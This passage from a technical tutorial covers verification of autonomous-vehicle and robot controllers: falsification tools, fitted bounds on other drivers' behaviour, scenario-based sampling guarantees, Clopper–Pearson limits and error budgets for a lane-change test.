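This protection covers only recorded behavior. In the same example, the first refit removed a failure at 0.8 m/s². If some real drivers accelerate that hard at 10 m but none of them is in the data, the refit has hidden a real danger where the controller is weak. The chance constraint is supposed to keep such cases rare, but repeated refitting on the same data weakens its guarantee. A failing run also usually passes through unrecorded states, where the bound depends on how the hyperplanes extend beyond the data.

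### Which snapshots to label

A ten-second counterexample recorded ten times a second has 100 snapshots, most of which show ordinary driving. If the tester labelled them all negative, the classifier would be trained to exclude ordinary driving too. Chen and colleagues select the "important" snapshots by rules they call ad hoc. The rules use the distance between the robots in one study and the sideways position of the autonomous car in the other.

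The selection can't remove recorded behaviour from the bound, but it determines where the bound tightens. Two testers with the same recordings and falsifier could therefore get different bounds, and one could pass a controller that the other fails.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues define a *critical time* that would make the selection more repeatable. It is the moment whose value equals the robustness of the whole run. For an "always" requirement, this is when the value is lowest. When operators are nested, the rule is applied to each in turn, from the outermost operator to the innermost comparison. In the earlier example of two cars that must stay 5 m apart, the critical time of Run B is 3 seconds, when the distance falls to 4.4 m.

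The action that causes a failure usually comes before the failure. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that finding the responsible inputs is harder than finding the critical time. As a simple rule, the tester could label the snapshots from the two seconds before the critical time. The tester could fix this rule before the first search, then check whether using one or three seconds would have changed the verdict.

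### The two robots

The first case study is a toy problem in which Chen and colleagues know the environment's true rule, so they can compare the fitted bound with it. Two robots move in a square, and each can choose any velocity up to a top speed. The specification is □[0,T] (‖p₁ − p₂‖ ≤ r), where p₁ and p₂ are the robots' positions and r is the communication range.

The first robot runs the controller under test. Its velocity is k₁(p_T − p₁) + k₂(p₂ − p₁), capped at the top speed, so it heads partly for a moving target at p_T and partly for the second robot. The second robot is the environment. Its hidden rule makes it spiral towards the first robot, anticlockwise in the left half of the square and clockwise in the right half, with bounded noise. For instance, if it is one unit to the right of the first robot, its velocity before noise and the speed cap is (−0.4, 1) in the left half and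 (−0.4, −1) in the right half.

Chen and colleagues collected the positive data by simulating both robots while the target moved at random. In the search, the falsifier set the velocities of the second robot and the target. They fitted a bound only for the second robot and let the target move freely within its speed limit. This is sensible because only agents whose unrestricted behaviour causes unrealistic failures need a bound.

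A first search with only speed limits broke the connection. The researchers then fitted three hyperplanes in each of two regions, and the algorithm tuned the dividing line between the regions. After five refinements, the falsifier found no more counterexamples. The learned dividing line was at 0.003, close to the true value of 0. In the positions Chen and colleagues plot, the bound allows the second robot to spiral in the correct direction on each side and rules out fleeing at top speed.

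The fit thus recovered the structure of the hidden rule. But the researchers made this easier by dividing the square by the second robot's horizontal position, which the hidden rule depends on. With human drivers, nobody can tell the algorithm which quantity matters. The falsifier can also make the target move in ways it rarely would at random, and so reach states where the recordings provide little information about the second robot.

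### The lane change

In the second study, the controller is a *model predictive* planner. At each step it plans several seconds ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, then replans. Its constraints keep the car on the road and out of the space around the human-driven car, and its objective draws the car towards the new lane. It predicts the human driver's motion by assuming that the current acceleration decays exponentially. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this prediction is inaccurate, and the falsifier can exploit the inaccuracy.

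Chen and colleagues argue that it is always safer for the driver behind to slow down, so the bound only needs an upper limit on acceleration. One might object that the planner reacts to the driver, who could brake first to invite the lane change and then accelerate. The test still includes that tactic, because the falsifier may choose any acceleration below the limit. (Anyone who reimplements the specification should note that the paper's collision formula swaps the length and width of the car.)

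The first search ended with the blocked lane change. After four refinements on the Ann Arbor data, the falsifier found no counterexample, so the planner passed. Chen and colleagues then removed the planner's collision constraint, and the falsifier found a run in which the cars collided.

This last experiment matters more than the pass because it shows that the procedure can still fail a bad controller. However, it tests only one crude fault. A planner with a safety margin half a metre too small, or one that reacts half a second late, would be a more demanding check. Any tester can easily plant such faults and count how many the loop finds.

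Over five runs, the mean run time was 4,977 seconds for the robots and 29.6 seconds for the lane change. The robot runs took 168 times as long, probably because the falsifier had to choose four numbers at each step instead of one, and because the robot study also needed a quadratic program for the projection and a search for the dividing line.

Chen and colleagues do not report the number of samples or ε for either study. Both passes show that the loop can work, but without these values a reader cannot calculate how much real behaviour the fitted bounds might miss.

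### Choosing a falsifier

Chen and colleagues used S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool that samples inputs at random and guides the sampling by robustness. Many newer tools exist, and Elimelech and colleagues sort the field by how the search proceeds:

- *Bayesian optimisation* learns a statistical model of how robustness depends on the inputs and uses it to pick the next simulation. It makes assumptions about smoothness that complicated specifications can violate, and its performance can then drop sharply.
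- *Direct search* learns no such model. It includes simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse input to escape a dead end, and evolutionary algorithms, which combine and mutate earlier inputs.
- *Planning-based* methods build a tree of partial runs and extend it one action at a time.

Planning-based methods suit an environment bound well, because each extension starts from a known state and the falsifier can pick the next action from S(x) without a projection. But Elimelech and colleagues point out that these methods are for specifications that a run satisfies until something goes wrong. A run doesn't satisfy "eventually complete the lane change" until the car reaches the new lane, so they are a poor fit for the blocked lane change, the first failure in Chen and colleagues' study.

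The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools on shared problems. In the 2026 edition, which Khandait and colleagues report, each tool had ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. The table shows results for a car with an automatic transmission, where the tool controls the throttle and brake in steps of at least five seconds. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the mean number of simulations in those runs.

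| Requirement | Random sampling | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
| After a shift into first gear, stay there 2.5 s | 10 (21) | 10 (41) | 10 (34) | 10 (36) | 10 (10) |
| After a shift into fourth gear, stay there 2.5 s | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
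| Speed below 50 for 8 s if engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 s | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |

CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses each input based on the run so far. ForeSee searches the parts of the formula separately to avoid comparing quantities in different units. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to generate inputs. Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, here uses a form of Bayesian optimisation.

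Random sampling does surprisingly well in four of the five rows. It fails completely in the first, where a violation requires nearly full throttle for most of 20 seconds and random values almost never stay that high. Another driver can also sustain dangerous behaviour in this way. A tester should run random sampling first, because it takes little effort and shows whether the problem needs a better tool, but shouldn't rely on it to pass a system.

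CRLFal looks like the strongest conventional choice in this table. It also found violations of a requirement for a line of five cars in eight of ten runs, after 44 simulations on average, while random sampling found none. It makes decisions step by step, so it could in principle learn how the bound changes with the state.

Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others. The teams also worked under different conditions. The Ψ-TaLiRo entry, for example, shared one budget of 1,500 simulations across all the requirements for a model. The team behind another tool, ATheNA, reverse-engineered each model to write hints for the search.

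The way a tool varies its inputs over time can matter more than which tool is used. For the first-gear requirement, random sampling succeeded in all ten runs with step-shaped inputs, but in only one when the rules left the shape of the signal open. When testing against a simulated human driver, the tester has to decide how often the driver may change acceleration. A search that fails with one change every five seconds might succeed with one every second.

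The organisers also recompute each reported counterexample with a separate program, which did not confirm some results from FalCAuN, a tool that samples signals only at certain moments. In the refinement loop, a false counterexample would add incorrect negative points and tighten the bound unnecessarily, so the tester should simulate every counterexample again before using it.

### Language models as falsifiers

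Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested a language model, GPT-5 mini, as the search program on 21 competition requirements. The model received the specification, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the ten latest attempts with the critical time of each. It then proposed one new input per round. It ranked first or tied for first on 14 requirements when compared with the best tools from the 2025 competition. On six of them, it found a violation in the first simulation of every run.

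A numerical optimiser knows nothing before its first simulation, but the language model knows that full throttle makes a car go faster. An experiment with the smaller GPT-5 nano shows how much this contributes. With numbered inputs and no names, it needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit of 120, and one run in ten failed. Once it knew the names and the specification, it needed 1.4 simulations and succeeded every time. (The competition problems have been public for years, so the models may also have seen some of them in training.)

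GPT-5 mini found no violation on four requirements. Two of these concern gear changes, where robustness is constant over large areas and so gives the model no sign of progress. Another concerns a steam condenser with a neural-network controller. FReaK, a tool that fits a simple surrogate model and calculates which states the surrogate can reach, found violations of all four in every run. The language model was limited to 100 simulations per run, compared with 1,500 for the other tools, which may explain some of its failures. Both this study and GLLMPro used language models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

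Total running time also depends on more than the number of simulations. GPT-5 mini took 81.8 seconds per round on the transmission problems, longer than the whole lane-change study of Chen and colleagues took. A language model is worth the extra time if one simulation takes minutes or hours, but with a fast simulator, a conventional tool can run thousands of simulations in the same time. With an environment bound, the model would also have to be given the corrected action along with its own proposal, or it would attribute the results to the wrong action.

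### Learned traffic models

A tester can also train a traffic model on recordings, instead of fitting a bound, and use it to assign a probability to every action. The search can then look for dangerous actions while penalising improbable ones, for example by maximising the probability of the action times the probability that it leads to a collision. However, a high collision risk can outweigh a low probability. An action with a probability of 0.2 and a 1% collision risk scores 0.002, while one with a probability of only 0.005 and a 90% collision risk scores 0.0045, so the search would choose the second. A hard bound would exclude that action however dangerous it was.

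*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this product but replaces it with a hard cutoff. Its model divides acceleration and turning rate into 63 values each, which gives 3,969 possible actions, and predicts the probability of each action. Twice a second, the adversarial vehicle chooses from the 20 most probable actions the one that brings it closest to the car under test.

SaFeR uses its penalty for another purpose, to avoid crashes that no driver could prevent. Cui and colleagues train a second network on 300,000 simulated interactions to estimate whether the tested car can still escape. Any action that leaves the car no escape gets a worse score than every action that leaves it one.

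They measure the collision rate, which is the share of scenarios that end in a crash if the tested car repeats its recorded path, and the solution rate, which is how often a planner that can react gets through. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset. Its last column shows how much the adversary's speeds differ from those of the recorded vehicle (0 means no difference).

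| Setting | Collision rate | Solution rate | Difference in speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most probable actions | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 most probable (SaFeR) | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 most probable | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 20 most probable, no escape penalty | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.187 |
| ADV-BMT, a competing method | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 20 actions nearly quadruples the collision rate, so a test limited to 10 would miss most of the dangerous scenarios. Raising it from 20 to 50 adds few collisions and makes the driving much less realistic. On a second dataset, nuPlan, SaFeR had a collision rate of 75.7% and a solution rate of 80.1%.

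Cui and colleagues chose the cut-off of 20 by comparing such results, and they give no guarantee about how much real behaviour it covers. Twenty actions may include almost everything drivers do on an empty road but leave out a good deal at a busy junction. A planner that survives SaFeR has handled a hard set of scenarios, but that set is not known to contain 99% of what drivers do.

A tester could add this guarantee with the calibration methods for frozen predictors. The score for each held-out recording would be the rank the model gave the driver's actual action. If the highest rank among 459 independent samples is 140, then with 99% confidence a cut-off of 140 misses at most 1% of new samples. Adding the guarantee would make the behaviour less realistic, as the table shows.

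The escape penalty makes sense when the aim is to find faults in the planner, since an unavoidable crash reveals none. But real drivers sometimes cause crashes that the other car can't prevent, and a test of how safe the system is on the road must include them. An environment bound includes them automatically, and the tester then has to examine each counterexample to see whether any controller could have avoided it.

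### When the search finds nothing

The *Part-X* algorithm (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) helps the tester judge a search that found no counterexample. It estimates the probability that a violation exists somewhere in the search space and the *falsification volume*, which is the share of the search space that leads to a violation.

The algorithm divides the search space into boxes and fits a *Gaussian process* in each, a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untested inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It classifies a box as safe if even the pessimistic prediction stays above zero throughout the box, and as violating if even the optimistic prediction stays below zero throughout. It splits the remaining boxes and runs more simulations in them, mostly where low robustness looks likely. It also returns to classified boxes and reopens them if new results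 contradict the label. Using many local models allows for sudden jumps in robustness, which a single smooth model would handle badly.

Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on how much of the space the algorithm misclassifies. The proof assumes that robustness is smooth within each of a number of regions and that the parameters of the Gaussian processes are known, whereas in practice someone has to estimate them. The limits are also loose for small samples. For one box with n simulations, the error limit at confidence 1 − α is at least

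(ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n

With 40 simulations and 95% confidence, this is 28% of the box. Reducing it to below 2% takes about 1,000 simulations in the same box.

In the 2026 competition, only Part-X supplied such estimates, and some of them fit the other results well. For the speed limit of 120, it estimated a falsification volume between 0 and 0.056%, which explains why random sampling never found a violation. For the engine-speed limit, it estimated 12% to 28%, and random sampling needed only 19 simulations to find a violation.

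Other estimates were wrong. For the requirement that keeps five cars at least 7.5 apart, Part-X gave 0 for both the lower and upper limits, although nine of its ten runs had found a violation. For the steam condenser, it found no violation and again gave 0 for both limits, but FReaK found one in every run. A reported volume of zero can therefore mean that the violations are too rare for the method to measure. Khandait and colleagues report these figures but do not analyse them in depth.

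A correct volume is still not the probability of a failure on the road, because it counts all inputs in the search space as equally likely, while real drivers take some actions more often than others. With projection, the volume also depends on the range the tester chose for the proposals. If the failure happens at the limit of 1 m/s², widening the range from 4 to 6 m/s² projects more proposals onto that limit and increases the volume, even though the controller and the drivers haven't changed.

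The estimate is more useful for judging the search. Part-X can analyse simulations that another falsifier has already run, without running more. The boxes it leaves unclassified show the tester where the search has sampled too little to support a pass.

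## Testing with sampled runs and no bound on the environment

A falsifier that finds nothing may not have searched well enough. The tester can instead draw the test conditions at random, run the system in each, and record one robustness value per run. These values give a statistical bound on how often future runs can do worse. This method needs no bound on the environment, no knowledge of the dynamics f, and no control over what the environment does.

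Testing with sampled runs needs the environment to take part in every run. For a lane change, that means real drivers on a road or a test track, because simulating a driver would require the model that the tester lacks. Replayed recordings are a poor substitute, since a recorded driver can't respond to a car that behaves differently from the one in the recording.

### The worst value in N runs

Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, write this test as a scenario program with one variable. Let r₁, …, r_N be the robustness values of N independent runs. The program is

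minimise ζ subject to ζ ≥ −r_i for i = 1, …, N

Its solution is ζ = −min r_i, so the tester only has to find the worst of the sampled runs. The one-variable formula used for the acceleration limit gives the number of runs needed, N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)). With confidence 1 − β, at least a fraction 1 − ε of future runs will be at least as robust as the worst recorded run. If that run's robustness is positive, then with the same confidence the system meets its specification with probability at least 1 − ε.

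In finance, the *Value-at-Risk* of a loss at level ε is the smallest number that the loss does not exceed with probability at least 1 − ε. Here the loss is the negative of the robustness, so if exactly 1% of runs have a robustness below 0.4, the Value-at-Risk at ε = 1% is −0.4. Akella and colleagues prove that ζ is at least as large as the Value-at-Risk, except with probability (1 − ε)^N.

The formula uses only one value from each run, so the number of runs needed doesn't grow with the complexity of the system or its environment. Because each run is one sample, the guarantee covers whole runs.

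Using more runs than the formula requires makes the worst observed value too conservative as a bound. Akella and colleagues drew 5,000 samples from each of three known distributions, repeated this 30 times, and found that every bound was above the true Value-at-Risk. But for the most skewed distribution, all 30 bounds at ε = 1% were at least 4.56 above a true value of about 9.2. A tester with extra runs should claim a smaller ε, or use the exact formula from conformal prediction to set aside the few worst values.

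### Three robots, then six

Akella and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of the Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots researchers can operate remotely. Three wheeled robots drive to random goals in an area of 2 by 1.2 metres. Within 30 seconds, each must come within 0.1 m of its goal, and they must always stay at least 0.15 m apart. The robustness is the smaller of the two margins. (The printed formula swaps the minimum and maximum over time, so anyone who reimplements it should follow the description in words.)

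For ε = 2.75% and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula requires 496 runs, and the researchers made 500. The lowest robustness was 0.0103, so every run passed by at least about a centimetre. Of 20,000 further runs, 0.13% scored lower. This agrees with the theory, which predicts that on average 1/501 of runs, or 0.2%, will score below the worst of 500.

They then repeated the procedure 50 times. The share of later runs below the bound never exceeded 1.14%, so the guarantee held every time. But the lowest of the 50 bounds was −2.26, so at least one of the 500 runs in that batch failed badly. The spacing margin can't fall below −0.15, so a robot must have stayed more than two metres from its goal. The guarantee that at least 97.25% of runs score −2.26 or better still holds, but it isn't useful for judging safety.

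So the same controller passed in one batch and failed in another, because its failures are rare. If one run in a thousand fails, a batch of 500 contains a failure only 39% of the time.

With six robots, 500 runs per batch were again enough, and the largest share below the bound was 1.46%. But a more crowded area may create new ways to fail, and the test limits only the total share of runs that fail. The researchers drew starting positions and goals uniformly, so ε describes a share of the possible set-ups. To make a claim about failures in use, the tester has to draw conditions as often as they occur in use.

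Value-at-Risk ignores how bad the runs beyond it are. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* averages the loss over the worst share α of runs, and according to the survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), more verification studies use measures of this kind. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) extends the scenario method to them, provided that the tester knows the lowest robustness any run could have. Call this value r_low and the worst recorded value r_min. For ε ≤ α, the bound simplifies: the average robustness of the worst share α is at least

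r_min − (ε/α)(r_min − r_low)

In the first batch of 500 runs, r_min = 0.0103, and ε is 0.92% at 99% confidence. If no run can score below −2.5, the worst tenth of runs has an average robustness of at least −0.22 at the same confidence. The bound is negative, although every run passed, because it allows for severe failures that 500 runs could have missed.

### Choosing the tests deliberately

Random sampling spends most of its runs on easy conditions. In an earlier study, Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, chose each test on the basis of the previous ones. They searched a simulator and transferred the result to the real machine:

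1. Search the simulator for the environment settings with the lowest robustness, ρ_min.
2. Run the simulator and the machine under the same conditions many times, and find a gap e that their trajectories stay within with a probability of at least 1 − λ.
3. If ρ_min ≥ L·e, the machine meets the specification with a probability of at least 1 − λ, whatever the environment settings.

The third step needs a *Lipschitz* robustness measure, one that changes by at most L·e when the trajectory changes by at most e. When the requirement is to stay inside a region or to reach it eventually, the distance to the region's edge provides such a measure, with L = 1.

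The researchers applied this to a Segway that must not tilt by more than 0.7 radians while it drives between goals. The environment consisted of two goal squares on a five-by-five grid and the moment at which the Segway switched from one to the other. The search settled on a worst robustness of 0.225 after about 125 of its 300 simulations. In 300 pairs of simulated and real runs, the gap was at most 0.125 about 95% of the time. Since 0.225 exceeds 0.125, they conclude that the Segway meets the requirement with a probability of at least 95%. It also did so in all seven hardware runs at the worst setting. (The paper's formula for the gap adds up squares without taking the root. Read literally, a gap of 0.125 would allow a difference in tilt of 0.35 radians, which would break the argument, so this is probably a misprint.)

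The claim covers every environment setting, including the worst, whereas random runs support only an average over settings. But it assumes that the search found the true minimum. The optimiser is proven to converge in expectation, which does not guarantee that this particular search converged. The 95% is also the raw share from 300 pairs, with no margin for sampling error. The tester must also describe the environment with a few numbers that the simulator can set. This is possible for two goals and a switching time, but not for another driver's reactions over ten seconds.

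### Runs that include failures

If some runs fail, the worst value is negative and the tester has to count failures instead. *Statistical model checking* estimates the probability that a run meets the specification from the share of sampled runs that do. To turn the share into a guarantee, the tester can use the *Clopper–Pearson interval*. With k failures in N runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is the ε that solves

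Φ(ε; k, N) = β

where Φ is the binomial tail from the scenario theory. If the true failure rate were ε, the chance of seeing k failures or fewer would be only β. With k = 0, the equation becomes (1 − ε)^N = β, so a batch without failures gives the same limit as the worst-value method. For 500 runs at 99% confidence, the limits are:

| Failures | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.92% |
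| 1 | 0.2% | 1.32% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.67% |
| 5 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 2% | 4.0% |

One failure raises the limit by less than half. The interval is valid for any number of runs, unlike the textbook interval based on the normal distribution. When no run fails, the textbook interval has zero width and would put the probability of failure at exactly zero.

The tester must fix N in advance. A team that keeps adding runs until the limit looks good enough has many chances to stop on a lucky result, so the stated confidence is too high.

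### Proving one part and testing the rest

Simulations take time, so several groups have tried to learn more from each one. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) built a tool that combines mathematical proofs about some conditions with simulations of the others. Their first example is an emergency braking system that takes the median reading of a radar, a laser and a camera. They assume that manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. Both apply in 35% of the scenes, so all the simulations can be run on the other 65%.

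After eight hours of simulation, the combined analysis showed that the system keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% for testing without the proof (both at 99.8% confidence). Without the proof, the sensors' combined reading failed in 220 of 3,594 valid runs (6.1%). With the proven scenes counted as passes, there were 197 failures in 5,519 (3.6%). The larger number of scenes would by itself raise the guaranteed probability by only about 0.2 percentage points, so most of the improvement comes from the lower measured failure rate. But the 6.1% and 3.6% are estimates of the same failure rate, and they differ by far more than chance would explain. One possible explanation is that the simulated sensors sometimes fail in conditions where the proof assumes they work.

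The second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, has no such discrepancy. The proof covers 53% of the scenes, and no run failed with either method. Without the proof, eight hours allowed 1,752 flights, which support a pass probability of at least 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. With the proof, 1,738 simulated flights and 1,980 proven scenes support at least 99.81%, so the upper limit on the failure rate fell from 0.39% to 0.19%. In general, if a proof covers a share q of the scenes, the limit is about 1 − q times what the same number of simulations without a failure would give alone. The result still depends on the assumptions about the sensors and how the drone responds to commands in wind.

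Writing the proofs used to be a major obstacle. Vin and colleagues spent considerable time writing the braking system's proofs by hand. For the drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes, and a proof checker verified them.

### Reusing runs on pieces of road

*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) splits the route instead of the conditions. The method simulates a car separately on a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout, then estimates the pass rate for routes that join these pieces. A car that has just driven along a straight road enters an intersection at different speeds from a car that starts there, so the method gives more weight to recorded runs whose starting state is likely after the previous piece. This technique, *importance sampling*, works only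 if the states at the end of one piece overlap with the starting states recorded for the next. The method also requires a controller that reacts only to the present state.

Across seven routes and four requirements, the estimates differed from direct simulation of the whole route by 3.9 percentage points on average and 11.6 at most. The largest error came from a route with its pieces in random order, where the starting states matched poorly.

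In 15 minutes, the method produced 14.6 times as many runs as direct simulation, partly because it could simulate the short pieces of road in parallel. Its estimates differed by an average of 0.029 from those it gave in a separate test with 1,000 runs per piece. For direct simulation, the average difference from its own test with 1,000 runs per route was 0.039. Comparing each method with itself cannot reveal a lasting bias. When both had the same total computing time, the average differences were 0.038 for the method and 0.039 for direct simulation. The main benefit therefore comes from reusing the same runs for many routes. This helps a team that wants quick feedback on an early design, but errors of several percentage points are too large to support a claim of 99% reliability.

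### When each environment has its own pass rate

An average pass rate of 99% can mean that the system fails in 1% of runs in every environment, or that it always works in 99 environments and always fails in the hundredth. To tell these apart, the tester has to sample environments, run the system several times in each, and account for sampling error in both the environments and the runs.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem for learned controllers that have to perform many tasks. Each "task" is a whole environment, with its own dynamics, goals and starting conditions. For each of n sampled environments, they make m runs and calculate a lower limit on the pass rate, which is wrong with probability at most β. They then count the environments whose lower limit is below a chosen threshold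 B. From this count, their theorem gives an upper bound ε, with confidence 1 − δ, on the share of all environments whose pass rate is below B. The theorem allows for a few of the lower limits being wrong, as may happen with hundreds of environments.

The paper's introductory example uses 250 environments, 1,000 runs in each and 99% confidence. If all 250 limits are above B and β = 10⁻⁴, the theorem gives ε = 5.9%.

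A plain union bound does better in this case. With β = 2 × 10⁻⁵, the probability that any of the 250 limits is wrong is at most 0.5%. The other 0.5% of the permitted risk covers the choice of environments, so (1 − ε)^250 = 0.005 and ε = 2.1%. The stricter β has little effect on the limits. An environment with 1,000 clean runs gets a lower limit of 98.9% instead of 99.1%.

More runs in one environment cannot replace more environments, because they only give information about that environment. One run per environment is enough to estimate how likely the next run in a new environment is to succeed. If 250 runs in 250 different environments all succeed, the failure rate is at most 1.8% at 99% confidence. But this test cannot show whether failures are spread evenly across environments or concentrated in a few. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that sustained reliability matters for a machine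 that stays in one place, such as a warehouse robot, whereas success on the next run matters when a single failure is unacceptable.

### Rare failures

For small ε, the number of clean runs needed is close to ln(1/β)/ε. At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs

N ≈ 3/ε

The tester needs 3,000 runs without a failure to show that a failure happens at most once per 1,000 runs. Showing that a car causes at most one death per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a death.

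RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. It noted that human drivers fail rarely relative to the distance they cover, which in the United States is nearly 3 trillion miles a year. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's finding that showing self-driving cars match a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Testing has to start again for each new software version that might drive differently.

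One way to reduce the number of runs is to test dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) describes this use of importance sampling in studies of self-driving cars. The correction requires knowing how often each situation arises in normal traffic, but the tester has no environment model to supply this.

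### Choosing between direct runs and a fitted bound

To show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, a tester needs 459 lane changes with real drivers and no failures. Fitting a single acceleration limit with the same ε and β also takes 459 recorded encounters. Direct runs must be repeated whenever the controller changes, so ten versions need at least 4,590. They need more if the team will accept whichever version passes, because each additional version is another chance for a bad controller to pass by luck. Dividing β by ten to account for this raises the requirement to 688 runs per version, or 6,880 in total. The same recordings can be used for all ten versions, as long as drivers respond to each version as they did to the recorded cars. The recordings can also come from ordinary human-driven cars, so collecting them doesn't expose anyone to an unproven controller.

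The direct test has a simpler guarantee, which doesn't depend on whether a falsifier found the worst case, on the shape of the bound, or on which snapshots someone labelled negative. A pass also relates directly to the specification. A fitted bound only limits how often the environment leaves a set, so the tester still has to work out what that means for whole runs.

When a system fails, the fitted bound gives the tester more information than direct sampling does. The falsifier produces a failing run in which the tester can see every action of the other driver, and it can search for more such runs nearby. Direct sampling may produce one failure in a thousand runs, or none. Weng and colleagues object that testers can't tell from a failure rate which states are likely to lead to failure. They instead use the same sample-size formula to find a set of states that the system very rarely leaves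 once inside. To do this, they assume that the tester can control the other traffic participants.

A bound obtained in one environment may not hold in another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use new data to calculate the probability that a model fitted in one environment also covers another. A team that reuses a bound at a new site needs a check of this kind.

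The fitted bound is the better choice during development, when the controller changes every week and the engineers need to know why it fails. Once the design is final, the team should add direct runs with real drivers, because these runs can reveal failures that the bound excluded or the falsifier missed.

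## Working out what a passed test guarantees

A pass with a fitted bound is based on recordings, which put an upper limit on how often the environment leaves the bound, and on a search for failures while the environment stays inside it. To say how often the system will fail in whole runs, the tester also needs a limit on how often it fails while the environment is inside the bound.

### The error budget

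Every violation happens either in a run where the environment leaves the bound or in a run where it never does. Therefore

P{violation} ≤ P{the environment leaves the bound during the run} + P{violation while it stays inside}

Sampling gives an upper limit on the probability of leaving the bound during a run. The limit is ε if each sample was a whole episode, and ε times the number of steps in a run if each sample was a snapshot. It is conservative because every departure counts as a failure, even though a driver who briefly accelerates a little too hard often does no harm.

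The probability of a violation inside the bound is zero only if no run inside the bound violates the specification, and establishing that takes an exhaustive check. One way is to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach. Another is to simulate a fine grid of driver behaviours and prove that robustness can't fall below zero between the grid points. Grids quickly become too large. If a driver can choose among ten accelerations once a second for ten seconds, there are 10 billion runs from each starting state, and simulating them at a millisecond per run would take 116 days.

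Chen and colleagues argue that in the lane change, slowing down is always the safer choice for the driver behind. If so, the tester might only need to simulate a driver who always accelerates as hard as the bound allows. But the tester would first have to check that braking early cannot do more harm, for example by leading to a state where the bound allows harder acceleration.

A falsifier that finds no violation gives no number for this part of the budget. Part-X does estimate a falsification volume, but that is a share of the search space, not a probability on the road. The result from Chen and colleagues shows only that their random search found no violation, although they write that their final bound "verifies that the MPC controller satisfies the specification" (MPC stands for model predictive control).

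### How the β values add up

A budget usually rests on several statistical claims, and each can be wrong because of an unlucky sample. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their β values, so ten claims at 99% confidence each guarantee only 90% confidence in all ten.

Kariotoglou, Margellos and Lygeros (2014), in *On the computational complexity and generalization properties of multi-stage and recursive scenario programs*, prove that the ε values and the β values of the stages both add up in a chain of scenario programs where each stage uses fresh samples. Testers sometimes forget to divide β among the stages. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* criticises an earlier study for using the same β at several stages, because the probability of an error in at least one stage could then exceed β.

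Kariotoglou and colleagues also choose the ε and β values that minimise the total number of samples. With their approximate sample-size formula and fixed β values, the best ε for each stage is proportional to the square root of (n − 1 + ln(1/β)), where n is the number of variables at that stage. If one stage fits 11 coefficients, another fits a single margin, and both have β = 0.005, the larger fit should get 63% of the total ε. This saves only about 6% of the samples compared with an even split, so an even split is usually good enough.

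### A budget for a lane-change test

In a hypothetical test of a lane-change planner, the team fits a bound on the acceleration of the driver behind and then freezes it. The team checks the bound on 1,000 independent held-out encounters, and the driver's acceleration falls outside it in two of them.

The team also has to allow for errors in the simulator. It drives 600 lane changes on a test track, with encounters drawn in the same way as the recordings, and compares each with a simulation of the same encounter. The car is never more than 0.3 m from its simulated position. If every part of the specification is a distance, a run that passes in simulation with a robustness of at least 0.3 m also passes in reality, as long as the real and simulated positions stay within 0.3 m of each other. The check inside the bound therefore has to require a robustness of at least 0.3 m instead of zero.

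| Source of failure | Evidence | Limit on share of runs | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver leaves the bound | 2 of 1,000 encounters | 0.92% | 0.5% |
| Car strays more than 0.3 m from the simulation | 0 of 600 paired runs | 0.88% | 0.5% |
| Violation without either of these | exhaustive check | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.80% | 1% |

The two percentages come from the Clopper–Pearson formula. With an exhaustive check, the team can say with 99% confidence that the car violates the specification in at most 1.8% of encounters like the recorded ones, or about one lane change in 55. That guarantee is far too weak for public roads, but each line of the table shows where more data would help.

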